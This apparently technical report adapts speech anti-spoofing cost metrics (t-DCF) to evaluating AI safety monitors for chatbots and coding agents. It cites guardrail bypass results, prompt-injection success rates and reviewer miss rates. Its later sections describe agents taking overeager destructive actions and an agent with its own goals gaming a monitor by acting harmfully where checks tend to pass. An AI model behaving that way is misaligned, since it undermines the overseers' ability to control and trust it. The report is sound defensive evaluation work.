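ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, had two tracks. Track 1 tested countermeasures alone, in a scenario where a fake recording of someone appears on social media and there is no verifier to protect. Track 2 tested complete verification systems, in a scenario of authentication by telephone. The changes of metric since 2015 have therefore involved separate choices about whether to include a verifier and whether to state the costs of errors.

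| Challenge | Main metric | Includes a verifier | States costs and priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | EER, averaged over attacks | no | no |
| 2017 | EER, all attacks together | no | no |
| 2019 | t-DCF | yes | yes |
| 2021, two authentication tasks | t-DCF | yes | yes |
| 2021, deepfake task | EER | no | no |
| 2024, Track 1 | minimum detection cost | no | yes |
| 2024, Track 2 | a-DCF, the cost of a complete system with one score per call | yes | yes |

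For Track 1, Wang and colleagues also report the EER and a measure of how well the scores work as log-likelihood ratios. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) describes a later competition whose speaker-verification track uses the a-DCF with the same costs and priors as Track 2.

In the open condition of Track 1, where teams could use outside data and pretrained models, the winning entry had a minimum cost of 0.0750 and an actual cost of 1.0000. Fourteen of the 34 entries in that condition had an actual cost of exactly 1, which is the cost of letting everything through. According to Wang and colleagues, the top systems had limited their scores to the range from 0 to 1. The organisers' fixed threshold for log-likelihood ratios was about −0.64, so every recording scored above it. Even the winner, which was the best entry at scoring real speech above fake speech, would have accepted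 every fake.

If the organisers had ranked entries by actual cost, the third-placed team, T27, would have won the open condition with 0.1375. T24, also third by minimum cost, would have won the closed condition, which allowed only the challenge's own training data. T24's minimum and actual costs were 0.2975 and 0.2976, which shows that a threshold fixed in advance can work almost as well as the best possible threshold, even on varied attacks.

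A weak detector can have the same problem. *ASASVIcomtech* (Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues, 2024) describes a closed-condition entry with an EER of 28.41%, a minimum cost of 0.6598 and an actual cost of 1.0000. The network fitted the training data very well but did not generalise, so even the ideal threshold would have removed only about a third of the cost of having no countermeasure.

### Calibration and new attacks

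Calibration can correct scores whose only problem is their scale. The developer uses labelled data to fit a formula that converts raw scores into log-likelihood ratios without changing their order. Martín-Doñas and colleagues did this for one of their open-condition models. On the part of the test data available during the challenge, the model's actual cost fell from 0.5647 to 0.0699. Its minimum cost stayed at 0.0354 because the order of the scores had not changed.

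New attacks can undo some of this work. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for detecting fake audio, tests two models before and after calibration on the ASVspoof 5 development data:

| Model | Data | Actual cost before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | development | 0.741 | 0.283 |
| ResNet18 | evaluation | 0.887 | 0.723 |
| SSL-MHFA | development | 0.121 | 0.047 |
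| SSL-MHFA | evaluation | 0.417 | 0.224 |

Calibration helped in every case, but the better model's cost was still nearly five times as high on the evaluation data as on the development data. The threshold probably explains only part of that rise. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the minimum cost of another ResNet18 countermeasure rose from 0.1374 on the development data to 0.5809 on the evaluation data. That model was much worse at telling real speech from fake on the evaluation data, and a different threshold or calibration formula could not have restored its earlier performance. For T05 in 2019, by contrast, a good threshold existed for the evaluation data, but the development data pointed to the wrong one.

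An operator who sees a high actual cost also needs the minimum cost on the same data to tell whether to look for a better threshold or a better detector.

### How often the EER picks a different winner

Rankings of countermeasures tested alone have usually changed much less when minimum cost replaced the EER than when actual cost replaced minimum cost. Among the ten best open-condition entries in ASVspoof 5, the rankings by EER and by minimum cost differ only by three swaps between neighbours. *AffectDF* (2026), a benchmark of emotionally expressive fake speech, also tests its models on the 2019 challenge data and finds that the minimum t-DCF follows the EER, with low values for models that have a low EER and values close to 1 for models that generalise badly.

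The system with the lowest EER did not always have the lowest cost. Rohdin and colleagues trained the same network with five ways of labelling its training examples. The version that also learned to identify the speakers of real recordings had the lowest EER on the development data, 11.89%, and a minimum cost of 0.1624. The version trained only to separate real from fake had a slightly higher EER, 12.16%, but a lower minimum cost, 0.1374. The team submitted this version.

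In *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5*, Yin and Zhao (2026) reported an improvement that did not show up in the EER. They added a training penalty for pairs of recordings in which the real one did not score far enough above the fake one. Averaged over three training runs, the EER stayed at 12.9%, while the minimum cost fell from 0.2662 to 0.2561. The actual cost fell from 0.3547 to 0.3160, but it varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

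The reversal in *Unmasking Deepfakes*, where the model with the lowest minimum cost ranked outside the top ten by EER, may come from a misprint. The appendix gives the model's EER as 5.44%, but the main results give 4.44% for what appears to be the same model, and the improvement quoted in the text matches the lower figure. At 4.44%, the model would rank fourth. That figure also better fits how EER and minimum cost are related in the other models, so this case is weak evidence that the two measures disagree.

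All of these comparisons except the one in *AffectDF* concern a countermeasure alone. They are relevant to whether to state error costs and how to choose a threshold, and their results would be the same if there were no verifier.

### What the second stage adds

Track 2 of ASVspoof 5 offers better evidence about joint scoring, because the a-DCF and the t-DCF used the same costs and priors. The a-DCF evaluated each team's complete system, including its own verifier. For the t-DCF, the organisers took the team's countermeasure and put their own common verifier behind it. Five named teams in the open condition supplied the separate scores this required:

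| Team | Minimum a-DCF, complete system | Minimum t-DCF, common verifier |
|---|---|---|
| T39 | 0.1156 | 0.4584 |
| T36 | 0.1203 | 0.4291 |
| T06 | 0.1295 | 0.4372 |
| T29 | 0.1410 | 0.4690 |
| T23 | 0.1492 | 0.4075 |

The rankings can be compared, although the absolute values can't. Of the five, T23 had the best countermeasure for use with the common verifier but the worst complete system. Different penalties for errors can't explain this difference in rank. The teams used different verifiers and combined the two scores in different ways, and a test of the countermeasure alone doesn't measure the effect of either.

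AASIST, one of the organisers' baseline countermeasures, had a minimum detection cost of 0.7106 by itself in Track 1, which is poor but clearly better than letting everything through. When they combined it with the common verifier for Track 2, the a-DCF was 0.6806, only slightly better than the 0.6869 they got with random guesses in place of the countermeasure. Wang and colleagues conclude that the countermeasure gave this system no useful information about spoofing. The method of combining the scores may be partly responsible, since AASIST's scores were also badly calibrated, but either way the system's users would have had almost no extra protection.

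Joint scoring can also change a ranking without specified costs. On the 2021 challenge data, Kinnunen and colleagues ranked the baseline countermeasures by their own EER and then by the t-EER, an error rate for the whole cascade that needs no costs or priors. The order changed, and baseline B3 had the best t-EER. The t-DCF showed the same trend. All the baselines were paired with the same verifier, so it affected the ranking by changing which part of each countermeasure's error curve mattered.

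The best countermeasures have since become far more accurate. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports a minimum cost of 0.00361 on Track 1 of ASVspoof 5, about a twentieth of the 2024 winner's. The model detects at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks, but it still has weak points, including fakes made with the voice-cloning program YourTTS. The harm these errors would do to a bank depends on how many YourTTS clones its verifier accepts.

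## Carrying the tandem cost over to AI monitors

Nobody seems to have published a tandem detection cost function for AI monitors. The version below is therefore a construction that applies the arithmetic of the speech metric to an AI monitor and the system it guards. Kinnunen and colleagues write in their t-EER paper that their method of evaluating two classifiers in tandem applies beyond biometrics, but a chatbot or coding agent isn't a classifier and produces no score to compare with a threshold. The t-DCF with a fixed verifier is easier to carry over because it needs only the guarded system's error rates on each kind of case.

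*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) comes closest to the idea. Gao studies monitors that read a language model's internal activations, and defines the value of an alarm threshold as the benefit of catching harmful cases, minus the cost of false alarms and the cost of running the monitor, but gives no numbers for these terms. The tandem approach splits the benefit and costs into measurable quantities, some of which are properties of the guarded system.

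### New roles for the bank's callers

An AI monitor may guard against people who misuse a system or against the system's own misbehaviour. The bank's roles fit the two situations differently.

| At the bank | Misuse of a chatbot | Misbehaviour by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder (target) | a legitimate request | a legitimate action |
| Ordinary impostor (nontarget) | a plainly harmful request, which the model should refuse | no equivalent |
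| Fake speech (spoof) | a harmful request disguised to get past the model's refusals | a harmful action |
| Countermeasure | a filter on requests | a reviewer of actions |
| Verifier | the model's own refusals | whatever stands between the action and real harm |
| Share of spoofs the verifier accepts | share of disguised requests the model fulfils | share of passed harmful actions that end in harm |

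The misuse column is close to the original. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so the model, like the verifier, stops some of what the filter misses. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests in a form that two text-only guards could not read, and neither guard blocked any. One model behind the guards gave harmful answers to 4 of the requests, and another to about 60. The false-pass rate was 100% in both cases, so the difference in harm came entirely from the guarded model.

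The t-DCF fits plainly harmful requests less well. It uses one false-block rate for both account holders and ordinary impostors, but a filter for harmful requests should catch the plain ones most easily. An evaluator can give the plain requests their own false-pass rate, or pool them with the disguised requests and use an average downstream harm rate. Pooling is simpler, but it is accurate only if the filter's errors aren't correlated with the model's.

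The order of events changes in the misbehaviour column. The guarded system proposes an action, the monitor passes or blocks it, and other safeguards may still stop or undo an action that passes. For example, a command to delete shared branches does no lasting harm if the server rejects it or a colleague has a copy. The downstream harm rate replaces the verifier's spoof acceptance rate, and it depends on permissions, backups and people as well as on the agent.

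Planted instructions, which hijack an agent through something it reads, can count toward either the downstream harm rate or the harmful share, depending on what the monitor checks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 such attacks ten times each. With no safeguards running, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% on average against Anthropic's latest models. For a monitor that screens what the agent reads, these are downstream harm rates. For one that reviews the agent's actions, they affect how often the agent proposes something harmful, so they belong in the harmful share. Counting them in both places would discount the harm twice.

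With OpenAI's reviewer switched on, 5.83% of the attacks on Sol still succeeded. The unguarded Anthropic models therefore did better than the guarded OpenAI one, although the attacks had been tuned against an older Anthropic model and may not represent attacks in general. Scoring the reviewer alone would not have shown this difference.

### The cost per task

If all harmful cases form one class, the t-DCF with a fixed guarded system reduces to

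expected cost per task = (legitimate share × cost of a block × system's success rate × false-block rate) + (harmful share × cost of harm × downstream harm rate × false-pass rate)

The success rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the system would complete without the monitor. It matters because, as at the bank, blocking a task loses nothing if the task would have failed anyway. The downstream harm rate matters in the second half because a false pass likewise loses nothing if no harm would have followed.

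The formula leaves out C0, the fixed cost of the system's own failures, because it doesn't affect how two monitors rank when they guard the same system. An evaluator who compares different guarded systems must add it back. Otherwise a system that never completed anything would look excellent, because blocking it would never lose any work.

Some published results let us check the first half. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests monitors on agents that plan and carry out physical tasks. Without a monitor, the agent completed 61.87% of the safe tasks. If a false block ends the task, and monitors block easy and hard tasks equally often, the completion rate with a monitor should be 61.87% times the share of safe tasks the monitor allows.

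| Monitor | False-block rate | Predicted completion | Observed completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, checking what the agent perceives | 2.68% | 60.2% | 59.20% |
| EMBGuard, checking plans, with camera image | 18.12% | 50.7% | 50.67% |
| EMBGuard, checking plans, text only | 26.76% | 45.3% | 45.15% |

The predictions are within about a point of the results, which is good support for multiplying the two rates on legitimate work, at least where a block is final. This agreement is not evidence about harmful work, where the monitor and the guarded system may well fail on the same cases.

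### Two monitors that change places

In an example with invented numbers, one task in 1,000 is harmful, a block costs 1, real harm costs 1,000, and the system completes 90% of legitimate tasks. The operator can choose between monitor A, which rarely blocks a task but misses many harmful ones, and monitor B, which is stricter. Each monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of legitimate tasks it passes and the share of harmful tasks it blocks.

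| | Monitor A | Monitor B | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-block rate | 0.5% | 4% | 0% |
| False-pass rate | 30% | 5% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84.75% | 95.5% | 50% |
| Cost per task, downstream harm rate 0.8 | 0.244 | 0.076 | 0.8 |
| Cost per task, downstream harm rate 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.05 |

With a downstream harm rate of 0.8, B's cost per task is 0.999 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 from false blocks and 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.040 from false passes. The total is less than a third of A's. If the downstream harm rate is 0.05, the cost of B's false passes falls to 0.0025, the cost of its false blocks stays the same, and A's total is about half of B's.

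The two are equal at a downstream harm rate of about 0.126. B's additional false blocks cost 0.0315 per task. B also stops another 25% of the harmful tasks, which saves 0.25 times the downstream harm rate per task, because the harmful share times the cost of harm is 1 here. Dividing 0.0315 by 0.25 gives 0.126.

Both monitors are better than no monitor in the two cases shown, though B is only slightly better in the safer case. If the downstream harm rate fell below about 0.038, B would do more damage than it prevented. A would still be worth using until the rate fell to about 0.006. B's balanced accuracy would be 95.5% at all of these rates.

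An ordinary detection cost function could also have put A ahead if the evaluator had assumed a lower cost of harm, because the harmful share, the cost of harm and the downstream harm rate matter only through their product. The tandem version gives the evaluator a reason to use a lower product for one guarded system than for another. It also lets the evaluator measure the downstream harm rate instead of guessing a lower cost of harm.

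Anthropic tested two configurations of Claude Code's reviewer that resemble this pair. The full pipeline, like A, blocks less and misses more than the fast filter alone. With the example's shares and costs, and with each action treated as a task, the filter alone would be better only if more than about 70% of the harmful actions it passed ended in harm. Anthropic's test included so few harmful actions that the true threshold could be quite different from 70%.

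Many researchers set a limit on false blocks instead of assigning costs to errors. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, look for the monitor that catches the most harm while flagging at most 10% of benign cases. Both A and B are within that limit, so B would win whatever the downstream harm rate. A limit is easier to agree on than costs, and it suits an operator whose reviewers can handle only so many alerts. But it would lead the operator of the safer system to choose the monitor with twice the tandem cost.

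Using a monitor can cost more than using none. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that predict when a simulated robot arm will fail, so that an operator can stop and reset it. They calculated the cost per completed task, counting a reset as ten times the cost of a typical successful run. One monitor caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so stopping early saved little time. It would have lowered the cost per completed task only with a false-alarm rate below 1.01%, and its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would have needed a false-alarm rate below about 3%.

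The real monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons on five measures of detection and timing, but they did not beat never intervening on cost in any of 15 comparisons. Every failure in these simulations was a timeout, so a missed failure wasted time but broke nothing. The same monitors might have been well worth running if failures had damaged the robot. One type of monitor did lower the cost in some tests where the researchers had weakened the robot's control and failures were more common.

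### When the threat is the guarded system itself

About the same number of criminals will call a bank after it buys a new verifier, but the number of harmful actions a coding agent takes may change a great deal when a company changes the model inside it. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it misjudges how much its action will affect, someone has planted instructions, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Only the planted instructions come from an outside attacker, as fake speech does.

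The formula can handle this if the evaluator gives each source its own harmful share, downstream harm rate and false-pass rate, and adds up the costs. False-pass rates differ between sources. Claude Code's reviewer let through 17% of real overeager actions, while a later version let through 7% of the artificial attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had written for it. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

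The evaluator must then measure the harmful share again for every new model. Suppose the operator in the example switches to a model that attempts harmful tasks half as often. The downstream harm rate at which A and B are equal rises from 0.126 to 0.25. At a rate of 0.2, the switch makes A the better monitor instead of B, although neither monitor has changed.

The extension fails if the agent reacts to the monitor. An agent with goals of its own might behave well when it expects a block and save its harmful actions for cases that the monitor tends to pass. A stricter threshold would then change both which harmful actions the agent attempted and how many got through. The formula could still describe the cost of a configuration already run, but the old error rates could not predict the cost of a new threshold. Banks have a milder form of this problem, since fraudsters also learn what works.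 When Anthropic introduced the reviewer, it wrote that it did not see misaligned goals in practice, and it tuned the reviewer mainly to overeagerness and honest mistakes.

### Retries and escalation

The bank's countermeasure ends the call, whereas a false block in Claude Code typically leads to one retry. If a retry is a tenth as bad as a lost task, the crossover between A and B falls from 0.126 to about 0.013, and the one between Anthropic's filter and its full pipeline falls from 70% to about 7%. How the agent responds to a refusal can therefore matter as much to the choice of monitor as the downstream harm rate.

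A retry can lower an agent's success rate, however. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) attached a critic to several agents. The critic predicted failed tasks very well, with an area under the curve of 0.94, and either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require several steps of research, one agent succeeded 70.3% of the time without the critic and did equally well with the best form of intervention. Another agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5%, even with the best form of intervention. Both agents had the same critic, but the second coped badly with interruptions.

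Vasudev and colleagues describe an intervention by two rates. The recovery rate is the share of failing tasks that it turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of successful tasks that it turns into failures. Intervening raises the success rate only if

failure rate without intervention > disruption rate ÷ (recovery rate + disruption rate)

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the critic did improve its results slightly.

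To use these rates in the first half of the formula, the evaluator multiplies the success rate by the disruption rate instead of the false-block rate, and adds the cost of the retries. The disruption rate already includes how often the monitor interrupts. The harmful half must change too, because after a correct block the agent may try another harmful route, and the monitor may pass it. The evaluator has to count the harmful tasks that end in harm after all the retries, and can't get this number from the false-pass rate on single actions.

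Escalation adds a person to the cascade, and that person also makes errors. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If monitor B sent every task it flagged to people like these, the share of harmful tasks going ahead would rise from 5% to 5% + 95% × 86%, or about 87%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a warning from the monitor should make people more careful than a routine prompt does. But an evaluator who counts each escalation as a successful block assumes that the reviewer never approves a harmful task.

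A monitor with several possible responses may also need more than a suspicion score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Chow's rule, a classical result showing that a threshold on a calibrated risk score is the best policy for a single decision under certain assumptions about costs. The paper points out that this result doesn't carry over to agents, because two runs with the same risk of failure can differ in how much an intervention would help.

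In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed an agent's runs up to a chosen point and then tried three continuations: letting the agent carry on, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Among the cases with a predicted risk of failure above 0.7, a handoff was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the risk score could not separate the two groups. They later tested two controllers on 300 new tasks, with a stronger model as the expert. The controller trained on the results of intervening handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%, while the one that used the risk of failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%.

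The cost function can handle any number of responses. For each kind of case and each response, the evaluator multiplies the share of such cases by how often the monitor chooses that response and by the average cost that follows, then adds up the products. Finding the average costs is the hard part, because ordinary logs record only what happened after the response the monitor chose. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried the alternatives by restoring saved states of their simulator, which is harder to do with a production database. When alarms triggered a scripted recovery movement instead of a full reset, the additional cost of running the monitors fell by a factor of 3 to 13.

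### Tasks with many steps

The countermeasure makes one decision per phone call, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in a task, and the monitor may judge each of them. Calculating the cost per task therefore requires error rates per task. Gao calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm on each action becomes 40% over ten actions if the alarms are independent. In Anthropic's test of the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, the false-block rate was only 0.4% per action. But at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, whether correct or mistaken.

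Gao also describes a monitor that did well on single runs but poorly on whole cases. Its area under the curve for telling safe runs from unsafe ones was 0.92. Gao then treated ten attempts at the same task as one case and set a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, a problem the area under the curve did not show. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and considers the evidence insufficient.

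Timing also matters, because an alarm raised after the agent has sent out stolen data is, for the victim, a false pass. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that carries out the attacker's goal. In one of their examples, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within this window. When users had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, some monitors separated harmful from benign conversations well, with an area under the curve of up to 0.95, but all of them were poor at raising the first flag within the window.

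The cost formula can adopt part of this by counting a late flag as a false pass. It should probably not adopt the rule that gives no credit for an early flag, because blocking a task before its first harmful step prevents the harm. A monitor that raises early flags without evidence will also block legitimate tasks, and the formula already penalizes those false blocks.

With planted instructions, one run can include both legitimate and harmful work, a problem the bank doesn't have. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues contains 947 runs in which the agent ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's work, which they count as benign. In another 938, the agent follows the planted instruction and also finishes the user's work. Stopping one of these runs prevents harm, but the user loses the legitimate work. The evaluator can add that loss to the formula as a cost of correct blocks.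 It is negligible when harm is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as a block, but could be decisive when the harm is mild.

### Harm of different sizes

The formula gives all harm the same weight, as the t-DCF does for successful spoofs, but an agent's harmful actions vary much more in severity than spoofs do. When Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model graded the harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Unrequested harm of 7 or more occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

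Using an average cost per harm gives the right answer if the monitor misses small and large harms equally often. Suppose that nine in ten harmful tasks in the example would cost 100 and the tenth 9,100, which keeps the average at 1,000. Monitor B misses 5% of harmful tasks. With a downstream harm rate of 0.8, the formula gives a cost of 0.04 per task for these misses. If the missed harms were all minor, the cost would be 0.004. If they were all serious, it would be 0.364, and B's total would be 0.40, well above monitor A's 0.244 if A missed small and large harms equally often.

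In principle, the evaluator can easily fix this by adding up the expected harm of each case the monitor passed, instead of counting the cases and multiplying by an average. But a severity grade of 7 doesn't mean seven times the harm of a grade of 1, so somebody has to decide how many lost scratch files do as much harm as one lost production database. A test with 52 harmful actions, like Anthropic's, will also contain very few of the most serious ones, so the estimate may depend on one or two cases.

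The evaluator must also decide what counts as harm. At the bank, whether the caller is the account holder is a matter of fact. The same command from a coding agent may be legitimate or harmful depending on whether the user authorised it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the command as authorised. If the people who label the test cases disagree about authorisation, both error rates will depend on who did the labelling.

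Some harms can't be added into the tandem cost. Claude Code now has a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the company, that the reviewer is designed never to approve, however useful the action might be. An operator can respect such a rule by ruling out monitors that pass too many of these actions, then choosing the one with the lowest tandem cost from the rest. The formula is of little use for a catastrophe that has never happened, because no test can measure its frequency or its downstream harm rate, and a small change in either guess could reverse the monitors' ranking.

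## How the errors of monitor and system interact

The tandem cost multiplies the error rates of the monitor and the system it guards. If a monitor passes 10% of harmful cases, and 10% of harmful cases would end in harm without a monitor, the formula predicts harm in 1% of harmful cases. This is correct only if the errors are conditionally independent, meaning that the cases the monitor passes are as likely to end in harm as the cases it blocks would have been. If the monitor and the system tend to fail on the same cases, harm will be more common than the formula predicts.

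### Five reasons for assuming independence

Kinnunen and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the assumption looks questionable, and gave five reasons for making it anyway:

- The countermeasure and the verifier do different jobs, since one checks whether the speech is real and the other checks who is speaking.
- Developers train them on different speakers.
- The verifier compares each call with one account holder's voice, while the countermeasure applies the same model to every call.
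- Different teams or companies may build them, with different ideas, software and training data.
- They usually work from different acoustic features and use different kinds of classifier.

These are reasons to expect different designs, but different designs don't guarantee independent errors. Kinnunen and colleagues acknowledge that some dependence can arise when both detectors process the same recordings. A bad phone line, for example, might make a customer sound both artificial and unlike themselves.

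Kinnunen and colleagues' main reason is still the practical one, that different parties can test the two detectors on different recordings. They suggest checking for dependence when someone has both sets of scores, for instance because they built both detectors, but leave a deeper study for later.

Most of the five reasons apply poorly to language models. A chatbot's refusals and the filter in front of it do much the same job of recognising harmful requests. A coding agent and its reviewer may come from the same company, have learned from much of the same text, and rely on the same user message to work out what the user has authorised.

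### What shared weaknesses do to the total

Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy, and each stage fails on 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each stage fails on 91% of them. Within each group, the stages fail independently. Each stage then fails on 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10% of all cases, so separate tests give the same results as before. But both stages fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or about 8.3% of cases, instead of 1%.

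The general formula adds a covariance to the product:

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the monitor's false-pass rate, p₂ is the share of all harmful cases that would end in harm without a monitor, and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. The covariance is zero if the failures are independent, positive if they tend to coincide, and negative if the monitor and the system each tend to succeed where the other fails. In the example, the covariance is 0.073 and the correlation is 0.81.

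*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study mistakes that two language models share. It also gives limits on the joint rate, which can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates or fall below either p₁ + p₂ − 1 or zero. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both would fail in 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, but the true figure could be as high as 5%.

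These limits make the independence assumption riskiest for the safest systems. If 80% of harmful cases would end in harm without a monitor, dependence can raise the harm to at most 25% above the prediction, whichever monitor is used. If only 5% of harmful cases would end in harm, a monitor with a 5% false-pass rate could let through 20 times as much harm as predicted.

The earlier comparison of monitor A, which is lenient, and monitor B, which is strict, shows how this could affect a decision. One task in 1,000 is harmful, real harm counts as a loss of 1,000, a block counts as a loss of 1, and 5% of harmful tasks would end in harm without a monitor.

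| Cost per task | Monitor A | Monitor B | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures independent | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| The monitor passes every task that would end in harm | 0.054 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| The monitor blocks every task that would end in harm | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.050 |

In the second row, both monitors still catch most harmful tasks, but the tasks they catch would not have led to harm anyway, so the operator would do better with no monitor. A has a lower expected loss than B in every row, but the two monitors' failures may not depend equally strongly on the system's. If A let through every task that would end in harm while B's failures were independent of the system's, B would be the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.038 against 0.054 for A.

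The multiplication is always valid if the downstream harm rate comes from the cases that this monitor passed. In the example with easy and hard cases, that rate is 83%. It is a mistake to use the 10% measured on all harmful cases, or a rate measured on the cases that another monitor passed. The downstream harm rate therefore depends on both the monitor and the system, and it can change when the operator moves the monitor's threshold. A stricter threshold may remove mainly the easy cases, so a larger share of the remaining cases ends in harm.

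### Lessons from redundant software

Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write programs for the same task, and a voter selects the majority output. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes, so that a majority of the programs would almost never fail on the same input.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development isn't enough. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the share of programmers, out of everyone who might have written the program, whose version would fail on it. Two versions chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the average over all inputs:

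P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)]

The first term is the product that independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. In the example with easy and hard cases, the variance is 0.073, the same as the covariance found above. If some inputs are harder than others for programmers in general, that is enough to make two programs fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts, even if the teams did not copy from each other or learn from the same teacher. The result concerns an average pair of programs, and a particular pair may do better or worse.

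In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and in 1984 the researchers ran every program on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

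Some of the shared faults were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were on tests that the other program also failed. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. So two stages can share a weakness and still rarely fail together, and finding out whether they do requires counting their joint failures.

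The extra programs were still useful. Littlewood and colleagues point out that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Knight and Leveson warn that their result concerns one small application and may not extend to others. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence without testing for it, but it doesn't show that a second check is worthless.

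### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy alone. They compared each model with similarly accurate models from other developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

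Kim, Garg and colleagues report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models on one public leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both fail and can't replace the product in the cost formula. It matters for a monitor that checks an answer by working out its own, because such a monitor will approve a wrong answer if it reaches the same one.

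*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) counts how often models fail together. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If the errors had been independent, all nine models would have been wrong on fewer than one pair, but they were all wrong on 51. Kohli calculates that the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and their majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single model.

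Kohli also tried to explain this by difficulty, grouping the pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed. This grouping accounted for only 7% to 14% of the accuracy that the panel lost because its members were not independent, depending on how fine the groups were. The result is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's theory, which defines difficulty relative to the population that produces the programs, since a sentence pair that is easy for people can be hard for language models.

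How often models fail together also depends on the form of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found some open-ended mathematics and coding problems that every model got wrong. Estimates from pairwise correlations understated how often this happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so an operator can't judge a cascade of three or more stages from the correlations between pairs of stages. When a set of hard science questions offered multiple-choice answers, there were almost none that every model got wrong. Multiple-choice results may therefore be a poor guide to agents that write code or messages.

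Gorbett and colleagues come closest to the two-stage case. They had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false statements, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input.

| Judged by | Both accept a false statement | Predicted by independence | Average correlation |
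|---|---|---|---|
| The models' text answers | 13.3% | 9.3% | 0.25 |
| Probes on their activations | 9.1% | 5.4% | 0.28 |

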